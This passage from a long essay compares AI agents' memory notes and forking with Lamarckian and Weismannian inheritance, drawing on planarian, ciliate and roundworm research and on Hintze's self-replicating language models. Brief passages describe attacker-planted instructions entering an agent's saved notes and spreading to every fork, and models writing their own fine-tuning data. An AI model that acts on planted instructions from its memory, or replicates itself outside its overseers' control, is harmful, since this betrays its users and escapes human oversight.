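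**The false lesson** has almost the same history. The agent acted, got a result, changed its behaviour and recorded the change, but it misinterpreted the result. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) points out that stored experience can mislead an agent whose underlying model is not competent to interpret its feedback. The note is Lamarckian in the encoding sense, because Hodgson and Knudsen's definition doesn't require the acquired character to be an improvement. It is not Lamarckian in the directed sense, because it doesn't help with the failure that prompted it. Koonin and Wolf would exclude it, since they hold that Lamarck and his followers meant only beneficial changes. Their reading is hard to reconcile with Lamarck's second law, which covers losses through disuse as well as gains.

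CRISPR therefore meets Koonin and Wolf's definition but does not clearly meet Hodgson and Knudsen's, while the false lesson meets only Hodgson and Knudsen's.

An agent's way of writing notes can be directed even if it sometimes produces a false lesson. The CRISPR system of *Escherichia coli* sometimes inserts a piece of the bacterium's own DNA, but it is still strongly biased towards foreign DNA. Judging an agent in the same way would require knowing how often its notes help with the kind of problem that prompted them, compared with notes chosen at random.

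The line the user typed into the parent agent's memory is true and useful, but it fails premise 1 because the agent did nothing to acquire it. It is also not Lamarckian in the encoding sense, since the agent's behaviour had not changed before the user typed it.

The directed sense is harder to apply. The user may have typed the line after seeing the agent pay somebody a hundred times too much. Then the agent's mistake caused a specific and helpful change in its memory, but it did so through the user's understanding. Juergen Brosius, who reviewed Koonin and Wolf's 2009 article, similarly suggested that genetic engineering might one day let people write acquired knowledge into the human germline, which he thought very close to Lamarckism. Koonin and Wolf answered that such artificial methods would be qualitatively different from naturally evolved mechanisms, and on their view the user's line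 would also be engineering.

The answer changes if the user corrects the agent in conversation and the agent then pays people properly and writes the note itself. The note is now the agent's own response to feedback on something it did. Claude's auto memory contains notes of this kind. They resemble the lesson about the database, except that a person supplied the answer.

The text from the web page entered the file through the agent's own activity, but someone else had worked out its content. The nearest biological parallel is horizontal gene transfer. Koonin and Wolf generally class this as quasi-Lamarckian, because most transfers aren't targeted at a particular need. They make an exception for cases such as a bacterium that encounters an antibiotic and survives by taking up a resistance gene.

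If the copied command fixes the error that prompted the agent's search, it is like the resistance gene and is Lamarckian in the directed sense. It is arguably a clearer case than the bacterium, because the agent looked for text about its own problem, while a bacterium is only more likely to pick up genes that are common around it. The command is Lamarckian in the encoding sense only if the agent tried it before saving it, because otherwise the note doesn't record a change in the agent's behaviour.

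An agent that saves a whole page may also store lines unrelated to its problem, including instructions that an attacker planted. Such lines are acquired only in the weak sense. Lamm and Jablonka use the term "infective inheritance" for viruses and other factors that an organism picks up from its environment and passes to its offspring, and the term suits these lines well.

| Entry | Weak sense | Encoding sense | Directed sense |
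| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lesson from failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False lesson | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line typed by a user | Yes | No | No, unless the user's response to a mistake counts |
| Text from a web page | Yes | Only if the agent tried it first | Only if it solves the problem that led the agent to it |

A fork receives all four entries in the same file, and the copying software treats them alike. How much this matters depends on what "Lamarckian" is meant to explain. The privacy risk that Lin and colleagues describe requires only the weak sense of the word, since private details can accumulate over generations however they got into the file. The hope that forks will adapt faster than agents that start afresh requires more, because an inherited note can speed up adaptation only if it helps with the tasks the fork will face.

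## Whether forking is inheritance, survival or teaching

Premise 2 of the Lamarckian argument is that a parent passes the acquired characteristic to its offspring by reproduction. Suppose, setting aside the objection about genotypes, that premise 1 holds for the payroll agent's note about the database. A fork of that agent starts the database before its first test. The fork may be the payroll agent, still doing what it learned on Monday. It may be a different agent that has read the payroll agent's notes, as an apprentice might read a foreman's. Or it may be the payroll agent's offspring and have inherited the note, as premise 2 requires.

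Watching the fork work can't settle whether forking is inheritance, survival or teaching, because the fork starts the database under all three explanations. The explanations differ on what counts as one agent and how the note reached the fork.

### Survival

A full fork starts with its parent's weights, conversation and notes. If the operator stopped the parent at the moment of copying, the payroll staff would notice nothing, and most people would say the agent had continued in a new session. It would be odd if leaving the original running changed what the copy was. So perhaps the original continues in two places, in which case the fork inherits nothing and its knowledge about the database needs no more explanation than the original's did.

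In an 1883 lecture on heredity, Weismann described single-celled organisms, which multiply much as forked agents do. Each grows to a certain size and then divides into halves so alike that nobody can say which is younger. He concluded that such organisms are potentially immortal and that each one alive today is far older than mankind. Their heredity is just the continued existence of an individual that gets smaller from time to time by dividing.

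In some single-celled species, an observer can tell the parent from the daughter after division. *Euglypha*, which resembles an amoeba with a shell, builds a second shell before it divides, and the newer shell is more transparent for a while. Weismann argued that this did not mean the daughter had a different character, because the living substance circulates through both shells just before they separate. A Claude Code fork can also be told apart from its parent, because the fork reports its result to the parent. By Weismann's reasoning, this would not mean that the two differed in what they had learned before the fork.

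Weismann applied this reasoning to acquired characteristics in an 1886 essay. If a single-celled animal struggled against currents until its substance became denser, both of its descendants would be denser too, because they are at first just its two halves. He thought a pianist's child could not inherit the effects of practice, but that the equivalent was inevitable in the simplest organisms. He called parent and offspring "in a certain sense, one and the same thing" but still wrote of a peculiarity passing to descendants, so he did not think the parent's survival ruled out inheritance.

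This was consistent with his own rule. Winther (2001) explains in *August Weismann on Germ-Plasm Variation* that Weismann used "acquired characters" only for changes that began in the soma and then reached the germ-plasm. A uniform cell has no soma separate from its germ-plasm, so none of its changes are acquired characters in that sense.

By 1891 Weismann had withdrawn the claim for every single-celled organism with a nucleus. Other biologists had cut up infusoria, a group that includes the ciliates, and their results convinced him that the nucleus holds what the animal needs to rebuild its body. Ciliates are single-celled animals covered in tiny hairs called cilia. When the ciliate *Stentor* divides, the rear half has to grow a new mouth. Use might have enlarged the cilia around the old mouth, but the rear half could inherit the enlargement only if the nucleus had changed to match, and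 Weismann saw no reason to think it would. He now believed that only the lowest organisms, in which nucleus and cell body are not distinct, pass on every change. No known cell is that uniform, since even bacteria have DNA.

Later work on ciliates went against part of this revision, Weismann's claim that mutilations are no more hereditary in infusoria than in larger animals. In the 1950s and 1960s, Tracy Sonneborn and other biologists studied inheritance in *Paramecium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when experimenters used microsurgery to alter the ciliary structures on a *Paramecium*'s surface, its offspring inherited the alteration. The encyclopedia classes this as structural inheritance, which does not depend on a change in the DNA sequence.

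So a change to a cell's body can pass to its descendants when the body divides. *Paramecium* is weaker evidence about learning, because the experimenter made the change and the cell did nothing to acquire it.

### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Evidence about learned behaviour comes from planarians, flatworms that have a true brain. If someone cuts one in two, the head piece grows a new tail and the tail piece grows a new head, including a brain. Many planarians also reproduce by tearing themselves in two. If a worm that grew from a tail remembered what the original worm had learned, the memory would have survived both the division of the body and the loss of the brain.

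In a much-cited experiment of 1955, the American psychologist James McConnell and Robert Thompson trained flatworms by pairing light with electric shocks. In 1959 McConnell and his colleagues reported that worms regrown from the tails of trained animals remembered the training. Stranger claims followed, including that untrained worms could gain memories by eating trained ones. Some critics thought the worms' senses had merely adapted to the stimuli. Some laboratories repeated the basic findings and others could not, and researchers eventually abandoned the subject.

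Shomrat and Levin (2013) revived it in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*. They blamed much of the confusion on small samples and on training by hand, so they used a machine that could track twelve worms at once. The species they used, *Dugesia japonica*, splits so readily that they had to keep the worms cold, dark and crowded to prevent it.

Shomrat and Levin kept groups of 20 to 40 worms for at least ten days in dishes with laser-roughened floors, and fed them liver there. Control worms had the same routine in smooth dishes. They then tested each worm alone in a rough dish with a little liver in one quarter, under a bright blue light. Planarians avoid light, so a worm would stay in that quarter only if it wanted the food enough. They measured how long each worm took to complete three continuous minutes there, and excluded worms that had not done so within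 an hour.

Worms familiar with the rough floor began feeding sooner than the controls, and the difference lasted at least 14 days. That is long enough for a new head to grow, so Shomrat and Levin cut the heads off trained worms and tested the tail pieces about ten days later. They found evidence of memory in a savings test, which measures whether an animal relearns something faster than an untrained animal learns it. According to Gizmodo's *Decapitated worms regrow their heads with old memories*, after one more training session the regenerated worms reached the food significantly faster than controls that had also had one session.

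A savings effect is weaker evidence than outright recall, and the laboratory's own account on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, acknowledges that the training could produce a more robust memory. Ten days on a rough floor might also have changed the worm's body, perhaps its senses, so that rough floors disturbed it less, without storing a memory of the place. Shomrat and Levin suggest that traces of the memory persisted outside the brain and shaped the new one, but Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013) says that they had not identified the mechanism.

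A more recent paper, *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, describes unsuccessful attempts to train two other species with light and shocks, using both historical and newer methods. These failures make McConnell's results harder to rely on, but they do not directly contradict Shomrat and Levin, because the species and the task were different. In 2022 one group reported, in work not yet peer-reviewed, that automated tests showed memory in the tail halves of planarians. *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* describes a small test of reward memory. The researchers trained six worms with sucrose and six with sucrose and a blocking drug, then cut each worm into a head and a tail. After seven days they recorded how long the regrown worms spent on rough and smooth surfaces. These experiments make memory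 after regeneration plausible, but the failed attempts and small samples leave it less well established than the inheritance of surface structure in *Paramecium*.

In *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi (2016) ask which half of a divided worm is the parent, which is the child, and whether either is older. They find no clear hierarchy but argue that biologists can still speak of inheritance, because information from the worm's life before it divided could pass to both halves.

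Neuhof and colleagues also propose that the halves could keep different memories, since the head and tail contain different cells in different states. If so, one worm could give rise to two unlike worms, and natural selection could act on the difference. An operator could similarly split an agent's memories by giving one copy its notes on testing and another its notes on salaries. Neither copy would then be the whole original, so it would be a stretch to say that the original survived as either one.

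### One agent or two

The survival description of a full fork has a problem once the two agents differ. Suppose that after the fork a user tells the copy that the file stores salaries in pence, but nobody tells the original. On Friday the copy pays everyone correctly and the original pays everyone a hundred times too much. If both were the agent that existed on Monday, they would be the same agent, and that agent would both have learned and not have learned that the salaries are in pence.

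In Claude Code, the original can draw on only the final result of the fork's conversation, so it is a stretch to call the two a single agent that knows something in one place and not in another. People do forget things in one setting that they remember in another, but they are searching a single memory, whereas the original and the fork have separate ones.

The better defence is that survival doesn't require identity. At the moment of copying, each agent continues the Monday agent as well as the other does, so picking one as the real survivor would be arbitrary. The Monday agent can therefore have two distinct continuations. This seems right, at least for a full fork. But it also means that one earlier agent passed its knowledge to two later ones. Weismann called this arrangement "parent" and "offspring" in single-celled organisms, so anyone who defends survival this way has to give up the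 claim that nothing is inherited.

### Teaching

The case for calling a fork a pupil is that the note affects what the fork does only as text in a request to the model, and would work just as well if a stranger had written it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb's classification of inheritance, which puts language in its own category, the symbolic inheritance system. They consider this system unique to humans, but if it can include anything nonhuman, a note in English would seem to belong there.

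The biologist John Odling-Smee instead distinguishes two channels of inheritance. The first runs directly from the inside of the parent to the inside of the offspring during reproduction, as with genes. The second runs through the outside world and includes learned behaviour and symbols. It also includes what he and his colleagues call ecological inheritance, in which organisms alter their surroundings and later organisms live in them. They compare this to inheriting territory or property.

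The comparison with ecological inheritance suits the shared files better than the conversation. According to Odling-Smee, ecological inheritance differs from genetic inheritance in that it does not pass through reproduction, continues throughout life, runs from many organisms to many others, and can reach recipients who are not relatives. All of this applies to the folder in which Claude Code keeps an agent's notes on a project. A session that starts next year can read the note about the database even if nobody forked the agent that wrote it. The parent can also read what its forks write, whereas a giraffe cannot inherit traits from its calf.

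The fork's use of the conversation is hard to describe as teaching, because the original agent reads the conversation too. Its software resends the conversation with every request, and the payroll agent started the database on Tuesday only because the software had included Monday's note in the model's input. If reading the note makes the fork a pupil, then the payroll agent was also its own pupil on Tuesday.

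Teaching also differs from forking in that a pupil exists before the lesson. Jablonka and Lamb emphasise that human learners rebuild what others tell them rather than copying it, in ways that depend on its meaning, the social setting and their own history. An apprentice who once lost a day's work to a crashed database will read the foreman's note differently from one who never has. A fork has no earlier history of its own to bring to the conversation, because the conversation is its history, and without it the fork would be a fresh instance.

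The teaching description is essentially correct if it is limited to the shared files, which reach the fork through its environment. The conversation reaches the fork by copying. If either one is removed, the fork may still get the note about the database from the other.

The encyclopedia defines an inheritance channel as a route from one generation to the next, and an inheritance system as a way of storing and transmitting what travels along it. One system can use several channels. DNA reaches a child through both the nucleus of the egg and its mitochondria, the cell's power-producing structures, and bacteria pass DNA to their neighbours as well as their offspring. Text is also one system, and it can reach a fork through both the copied conversation and the folder.

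The philosopher James Griesemer and his colleagues argue that channels can be physically separate even when they carry overlapping information. An operator could separate an agent's channels by changing one after the fork. For example, the operator could correct the shared file's false note about deleting the cache folder, make sure the fork opens the file again, and leave the fork's conversation alone. If the fork then stops deleting the folder, the correction reached it through the environment; if it doesn't stop, the copied conversation is probably still guiding it.

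Two of the properties that Jablonka and Lamb use to compare inheritance systems also help. The first is whether a behaviour must be visible before it can spread. Blue tits learned to open milk bottles from experienced birds or from bottles that were already open, so a bird that knew the trick but never used it would not have passed it on. A fork receives notes that its parent never acted on, so this can't be imitation, but it could be like reading, since books also transmit unused knowledge. The second is whether information passes only to offspring or also to neighbours. This property does separate the two channels, because only the fork receives the copied conversation, while any agent with access can read the folder.

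### Inheritance

Resemblance alone does not show inheritance, because parent and fork share many traits that were not copied from one to the other. Both write fluent English, but so does every other run of the same weights, because the developer's training gave them all that ability. By contrast, the fork has the habit of starting the database first because the software copied the parent's memory. The parent gained that habit on Monday, and other runs of the same weights lack it.

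The fork also counts as an individual member of a population, because an operator can stop it without stopping the parent, it can learn things the parent does not, and an operator can fork it in turn. It can have descendants even though the software does the copying, just as viruses have descendants even though they depend on the cells they infect to copy them.

Griesemer's account of reproduction is a more serious obstacle. He sets two conditions for a reproducer. Part of the parent must become part of the offspring, which he calls material overlap, and the parent must pass on the means to develop the capacity to reproduce. A dividing amoeba meets the first condition, and so does a flatworm's detached tail. A fork does not, because the computer copies the text and leaves the original in place. Parent and fork may use the same weights on the provider's servers, but the parent doesn't hand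 over any part of them. The fork also fails the second condition because it doesn't develop. It starts with everything its parent could do, apart from any limit that the software sets on further forking. By this standard, forking an agent is closer to copying than to reproduction.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, answers that both conditions are too strong, since evolution by natural selection requires neither. A population can evolve if new individuals resemble the ones they came from and some leave more successors than others. Forks can meet this weaker standard. This does not prove that a fork is offspring in every sense, and a biologist interested in how bodies grow has good reason to keep Griesemer's definition. But the weaker standard is enough for the comparison with Lamarck, because his second law concerns what the next generation starts with and would lose little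 if the matter in each generation were entirely new.

### Three ways to pass on the same notes

Whether forking is best described as inheritance, survival or teaching depends on the recipient. Suppose the payroll agent has finished Monday's work and its notes include the lesson about the database.

In the first case, the operator makes a full fork on Monday evening. In the second, the operator starts a fresh instance on Thursday, lets it work on invoices for an hour and then hands it the notes. In the third, the operator gives the notes to an agent that runs on another company's model and has been doing the accounts for a year.

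| Recipient | Survival | Teaching | Inheritance by reproduction |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Full fork | Plausible, if survival can branch | Plausible for shared files, poor for the conversation | Yes, unless reproduction requires material overlap |
| Fresh instance given the notes later | Weak | Good | No |
| Agent with different weights | Very weak | Good | No |

The second case is harder for the survival description than it looks. The fresh instance has the original's weights and notes, and the payroll agent may have had little more than that when it started work on Tuesday. Anyone who says that the same agent came back on Tuesday needs a reason to deny that it also came back on Thursday. One reason, though not a strong one, is that the fresh instance has already spent an hour on invoices when the notes arrive, so they add to a history of its own without replacing it.

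If the operator had supplied the notes at the start, that reason would no longer apply. The copy would have begun with part of its parent's memory, as many agents do, and both survival and inheritance would be more plausible. The line between the first two cases is therefore not sharp, and it depends on when the notes arrive and how much comes with them.

In the third case, the recipient already had its own weights and a year of its own memory when it saw the notes. It resembles the payroll agent in one habit and perhaps nothing else. The biologists Heikki Helanterä and Tobias Uller classify inheritance by its effects on evolution. They use "acquisition" for traits that come from someone other than a parent, as in many forms of learning. The second and third cases fit that category, and the full fork fits their category of vertical transmission, from parent to offspring.

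Premise 2 requires the characteristic to pass by reproduction, and neither the Thursday instance nor the other company's agent is the payroll agent's offspring. Under a broad enough definition of inheritance, all three recipients might inherit the note. The encyclopedia uses "parent" for any individual that transmits something, whether or not it is a genetic parent, and developmental systems theory is broader still.

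Much of what an operator would want to know does not depend on whether forking is called inheritance, survival or teaching. In each case, an agent that reads the note about the database and acts on it saves an hour. An agent that acts on the false lesson wastes ten minutes on every run, and private details in the notes are exposed to whoever works with the recipient. How well a model uses notes that a different model wrote has to be tested by experiment.

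Whether forking is described as inheritance or survival affects how agents and generations are counted. If an operator makes a hundred forks and keeps the ten that do best, the forks count as a hundred offspring and a round of selection under the inheritance description. Under the strict survival description, there is one agent, first in a hundred places and then in ten, and no generation has passed. A claim that agents adapt faster "per generation" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses one of these descriptions.

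How fast a lesson can spread depends on the method of transfer, whatever that method is called. Suppose one of a hundred agents has learned about the database. To spread the lesson by full forks alone without increasing the number of agents, the operator has to replace the other ninety-nine with copies and lose whatever they had learned. If the operator hands out the notes instead, the ninety-nine can keep their memories and add the lesson to them.

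## Whether anything in an AI agent corresponds to the Weismann barrier

Under the Weismann barrier, experience cannot change the germline, and nothing outside the germline passes to offspring. An AI agent could meet one of these conditions without the other. Which conditions it meets depends on what counts as its germline, which writers on AI have defined in two incompatible ways.

### Weights as the germline

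The more common answer is the weights. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares them to DNA and compares the text in a prompt to epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses without changing the DNA sequence. A guide to SQL, a database query language, makes a general model act as a database specialist, much as epigenetic marks make one cell a muscle cell and another a skin cell. *Model Medicine* (2026) similarly divides an agent into a Core (its weights) and a Shell (which includes its memory files). The comparison with marks is imperfect because marks only select from what the DNA already contains, while the payroll agent's note about the database adds information that the weights never contained.

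If the weights are the germline and memory is the soma, an agent's germline is better protected than any animal's. An animal's body feeds its germ cells, and those cells also mutate, whereas a payroll agent can work for a year without changing its weights.

An AI agent has only part of the Weismann barrier. Its memories do not alter its weights, but its fork receives those memories along with the use of the weights. Animals do not inherit their parents' memories this way because each animal starts life as a single cell, which cannot contain its parent's brain.

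Lin and colleagues trace the privacy risk to the formats in which agents save their memory, which often do not clearly separate general task knowledge from private details. Descendants inherit text that an attacker has planted in the same way, so the attacker does not have to plant it again in each one.

Another weakness of treating the weights as a germline is that an agent uses its weights in everything it does, whereas a pianist's germline plays no part in her playing. Estep (2026) notes in *Instrumental succession* that AI systems, unlike animals, need not keep their innate knowledge in a carrier separate from the brain.

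An artificial agent can be built with a separate germline. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Machine Zygote*, simulated agents that each had a list of 102 numbers used only for producing descendants. The program mutated and mixed two parents' lists, grew a controller from the result and froze the controller before testing it. Nothing the controller did could change the list. Language models have no such list, and the same weights that produce their behaviour are passed to their descendants.

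### Whatever is copied as the genotype

The other answer starts from copying. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, define the genotype as whatever one generation transmits to the next and the phenotype as whatever determines an individual's survival and reproduction, regardless of what either is made of.

By this definition, the payroll agent's notes belong to its genotype as much as its weights do. The copying software determines what counts as soma. If copies receive the notes but not the conversation, the conversation is soma. If they receive the conversation too, the soma is only the working state that the software discards, such as a half-finished reply or a running program.

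*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) draws the line in much the same place. It calls agents "Lamarckian machines" because a new agent inherits what an earlier one wrote to persistent storage. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025), which concerns computer systems in general, maps heritable material onto data and the mortal body onto the schema, the structure that organises the data. It calls this a simplification. Applied to an agent, this mapping would make the notes heritable and the software that organises them part of the mortal body, but a copy usually inherits that software too.

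On this second mapping, anything the fork receives is already part of the genotype, so memory doesn't have to cross into it when the agent forks. Whether there is a barrier depends on whether the parent's activity can change what its copies will receive. An agent that writes its own notes can make such changes, so it has no barrier.

The two mappings describe the same events in a fork and differ only in terminology. The second is better for studying Lamarckian inheritance because it covers everything a copy starts with. The first is still useful for asking whether experience can change the model itself.

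### Barriers that a designer can switch on

A fork inherits the agent's acquired memories and skills, but an operator can prevent this by starting a fresh instance instead. The result resembles inheritance in animals, where a pianist keeps her technique for life but her children start without it.

Read-only notes block the other route. The operator writes the notes, every copy receives them, and no agent can edit them. The agent may still learn about the database during a conversation, but it can't add what it learns to the notes its copies will receive. On the second mapping, read-only notes are the closest equivalent to a protected germline.

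*Model Medicine* describes a case with both restrictions. An agent that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could edit its SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files. Its subagent ran on the same weights but had only the experience of its own session and could not write to persistent files. Whatever the subagent learned from the posts it read would be lost when its session ended, unless the main agent recorded it.

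A reset goes further than Weismann's barrier because it deletes the agent's memory between jobs, so the agent itself loses what it learned. Something similar happens in the germline. Rivoire and Leibler cite evidence that the early germ cells of mice erase many of the epigenetic marks on their DNA. Mammals thus erase some of what their offspring could otherwise inherit, as well as keeping germ cells separate from the rest of the body.

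These barriers work only if they cover every place where an agent stores what it learned. An agent with read-only notes may still save a lesson in a script. Designers can also make a barrier selective, as L3M does by requiring a person to publish any change to a shared persona.

### Routes from experience into weights

Weights stay frozen until somebody trains them again. The most direct way to get experience into them is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on a thousand records of the payroll agent starting the database before its tests. The new model may do the same without any note. If so, a fresh instance would have the habit even if the operator withheld the agent's memory. The habit would also be harder to remove, since an operator can delete a line from a file but cannot easily find the corresponding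 numbers among billions of weights.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model, frozen while in use, as an organism, and the models that developers derive from it by fine-tuning or retraining as its descendants. On this view, a model's lifetime is its period of use, and training its successor on records from that period passes on what its agents learned.

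A model can also produce the training examples. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites SEAL, a 2025 system by Zweiger and colleagues in which a language model writes its own fine-tuning data and updates its weights on it. The paper also cites later systems in which models curate their data over several rounds of fine-tuning. Because the model's output in such systems helps determine how its weights change, the systems have no protected germline, even on the first mapping.

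The third route is less direct. People publish text and code that models wrote, and developers may later collect it for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Estep compares all pre-training to Lamarckian inheritance, because the expressions people use most are the most common in the training text and so become embedded in the model. This resembles the law of use and disuse, but people acquired those habits of speech and a model received them, so the process is closer to teaching than to inheritance from a parent.

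The analogy is closer when the training text includes the output of earlier models, because a model is then one of the sources. Even so, the payroll agent's discovery might be one line among trillions of words. This route also loses information. Hintze cites studies in which successive generations of models, each trained on other models' output, lost rare material and eventually collapsed unless real data kept being added.

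### Hintze's self-replicating models

Hintze asked whether language models could meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. He compared five ways a model could reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring receives | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | Replicates, but cannot evolve without variation |
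| Retraining from a text genome | A program that trains a new model | Replicates and improves under selection |
| Copying and mutating the weights | Slightly altered weights | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The text genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Copies the genome almost exactly but the knowledge only in part |
| Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Not tested |

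The text genome in the second row is a short program. Running it trains a small language model to write out the same program, and any copying errors are mutations. The first version was 1,791 bytes long, and about 14 of every 20 copies were exact. All its mutations broke the program. Hintze therefore added comments, which the computer ignores, and found that a harmless error in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring and to all 20 offspring of one of those.

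He then let selection act on a population of 100 that started from a deliberately poor copier. Within 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a viable model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%.

Hintze's software prevented offspring from copying their parent's weight file, so everything they inherited had to pass through the text. Forked agents have no such restriction. Hintze's software still left the germline (the text) unprotected from the soma (the trained network), because the parent's network wrote the text for the next generation and a fault in the network could become hereditary.

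The third row is closer to Weismann's scheme. The weights were the genotype, and the program they produced was the phenotype. Offspring received the weights, with random changes, but not their parent's program. Each program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection favoured models whose controllers played well.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers at first handled 50% of the trials correctly and on average reached only 57 to 60%. Most mutations that changed the program damaged its copying instructions, and at the highest rate most populations died out. Twelve survived because two stray characters had turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so every later copy was exact and the populations stopped evolving.

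By contrast, a lineage with a text genome produced a perfect controller in 107 steps. Its program targeted its changes at the controller and left the copying instructions mostly unchanged. An agent's memory offers a similar advantage because the agent can rewrite its notes without changing the software that copies them. Because forks of one agent have the same weights, memory is the main source of heritable differences between them. Hintze's models had no notes, so his experiments don't test this directly.

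For teaching, he used a real pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The parent generated text, and a child with random initial weights was trained to match the parent's probabilities for each possible next token. The child was also trained to write the genome. After training on 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented high-end processor, the child beat chance on standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. Most of its copies of the genome worked. It retained more of the facts that the parent had predicted with the most confidence, so a rare fact is more likely to be lost through teaching by example than through copying a file.

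Hintze calls the untested fifth way "Lamarckian self-modification" and contrasts it with Darwinian evolution. The contrast is too sharp, because natural selection can also act on acquired differences. Whether the fifth way would be Lamarckian depends on where the training texts come from. Random changes to the texts, which his comparison lists as the source of variation, would be ordinary mutations, but records of what the parent learned at work would be much closer to acquired characteristics.

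### Plants and worms

Rivoire and Leibler say that many if not most living things, including plants, lack a Weismann barrier. A plant's flowers develop from the same growing shoots as its leaves, so a mutation in a shoot can end up in the seeds. This still isn't Lamarckian inheritance in the directed sense, because the plant did not produce the mutation in response to a need, and the lack of a barrier doesn't make the mutation useful.

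Acquired changes can affect evolution even when a barrier prevents offspring from inheriting them. *Cooperation between genetic mutations and phenotypic plasticity can bypass the Weismann barrier* (Nishikawa and Kinjo, 2013) describes a simulation in which such changes helped some individuals survive, and helpful mutations then accumulated in their descendants.

The best-known recent claim that learning crosses the barrier in an animal concerns *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm. The worms usually prefer PA14, a disease-causing strain of bacteria, when they first meet it, but avoid it after 24 hours on it. Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported in 2019 that untrained descendants also avoided PA14, for up to four generations (MacNeil, 2025, *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*). The same group later reported in *A natural bacterial pathogen of C. elegans uses a small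 RNA* that avoidance of a different bacterium also lasted four generations and disappeared in the fifth.

The grandchildren matter most because they do not yet exist during the training. A trained worm already has fertilised eggs inside it at that point, so the bacteria might affect the children directly.

In *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025) found avoidance in trained worms and often in their children, but not reliably in their grandchildren. They varied the temperature and lighting and tried bacteria from Murphy's laboratory, but still did not see a reliable effect in grandchildren. Murphy's group replied in *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* that it consistently saw the effect in grandchildren under its own training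 conditions.

Much of the dispute is about how to record a worm's choice. In the test, worms roam for an hour between a spot of PA14 and a spot of their usual food. Murphy's group put sodium azide on both spots to paralyse each worm where it first arrived. Gainey and colleagues often chilled the plate at the end of the hour instead. By then, a worm with no inherited avoidance might have visited the PA14, learned to avoid it and left. Untrained control worms would then look like the descendants of trained ones, and the test would miss an inherited difference.

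This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Gainey and colleagues also ran a few tests with azide and still saw no avoidance in grandchildren. They raise a different possibility, that untrained worms choose PA14 because their usual food mildly harms them. If so, the conditions in which a laboratory grows that food could change how the controls behave.

Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, repeated the test with azide in a third laboratory. They scored each plate as follows:

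```
choice index = (worms on usual food − worms on PA14) / (worms on either)
```

Untrained worms scored about −0.4, meaning they preferred PA14. Both the children and grandchildren of trained worms scored significantly higher, though the effect was weaker than in the trained worms. MacNeil considers this an important validation of the Princeton results. The finding makes inheritance by grandchildren more likely than not. But Akinosho and colleagues did not run the chilled version for comparison, so they can't tell from this result whether azide explains the disagreement.

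Another roundworm, *Pristionchus pacificus*, also provides support for inheritance of this general kind. In *The logic of transgenerational inheritance in a nematode worm*, Quiobe, Kalirad and Sommer (2026) studied a cannibalistic trait that vitamin B12 can trigger and that later generations inherit, although the worms do not learn this trait.

Inherited avoidance in *C. elegans* weakens and then vanishes, whereas an agent's note remains the same after a hundred forks unless someone edits or deletes it. Whether this persistence is an advantage depends on how long the note stays true.

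### When selection favours a barrier

Rivoire and Leibler asked whether natural selection could favour a barrier in the first place. In their model, each individual has one trait, such as the length of a giraffe's neck, and the environment in each generation is the value of that trait that would be best. Individuals further from the best value have fewer offspring. The relevant version of the model has three rules:

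```
phenotype            = inherited genotype + developmental noise
transmitted genotype = λ × inherited genotype + ω × phenotype + mutation
next environment     = a × current environment + random change
```

The number ω (omega) measures the feedback from phenotype to transmitted genotype. If ω is zero, nothing that happens to the phenotype affects what offspring receive. If ω is zero but λ (lambda) is above zero, offspring still inherit something from the parent's genotype, which is Weismann's arrangement. The number a measures how closely each environment resembles the one before it.

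Rivoire and Leibler judged each combination of λ, ω and mutation by the population's long-run growth rate, because a population with a higher rate eventually displaces one with a lower rate. They then searched numerically for the best combination in different environments.

Feedback can help even though the developmental noise is random. Suppose that every genotype is 0, the best value is 2, and the noise and the tolerance of selection both have a variance of 1. The phenotypes average 0, but individuals closer to 2 have more offspring, so the parents' average phenotype, weighted by number of offspring, is 1. Passing on the phenotype therefore moves the next generation's average towards 2, while passing on only the genotype leaves it at 0.

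The best value of ω is still zero in two limiting cases. One is an environment with no correlation between generations, where a is zero. Knowing that 2 was best for the parents then doesn't help predict what will be best for their offspring. If the long-run average is 0, moving the offspring to 1 takes them further, on average, from the value that will be best for them. Variation among offspring does help when fluctuations are large, but random mutation can provide it without following the last environment.

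The best λ is also zero in this case. Rivoire and Leibler do not regard this case as an isolated germline, because there is no useful inheritance for a barrier to protect.

The other case is a deterministic environment, which in this model is one whose fluctuations shrink to zero, so the best value stays constant. Selection can then bring every genotype to exactly that value. Phenotypes differ from it only because of developmental noise, and feedback from phenotype to genotype would pass that noise on.

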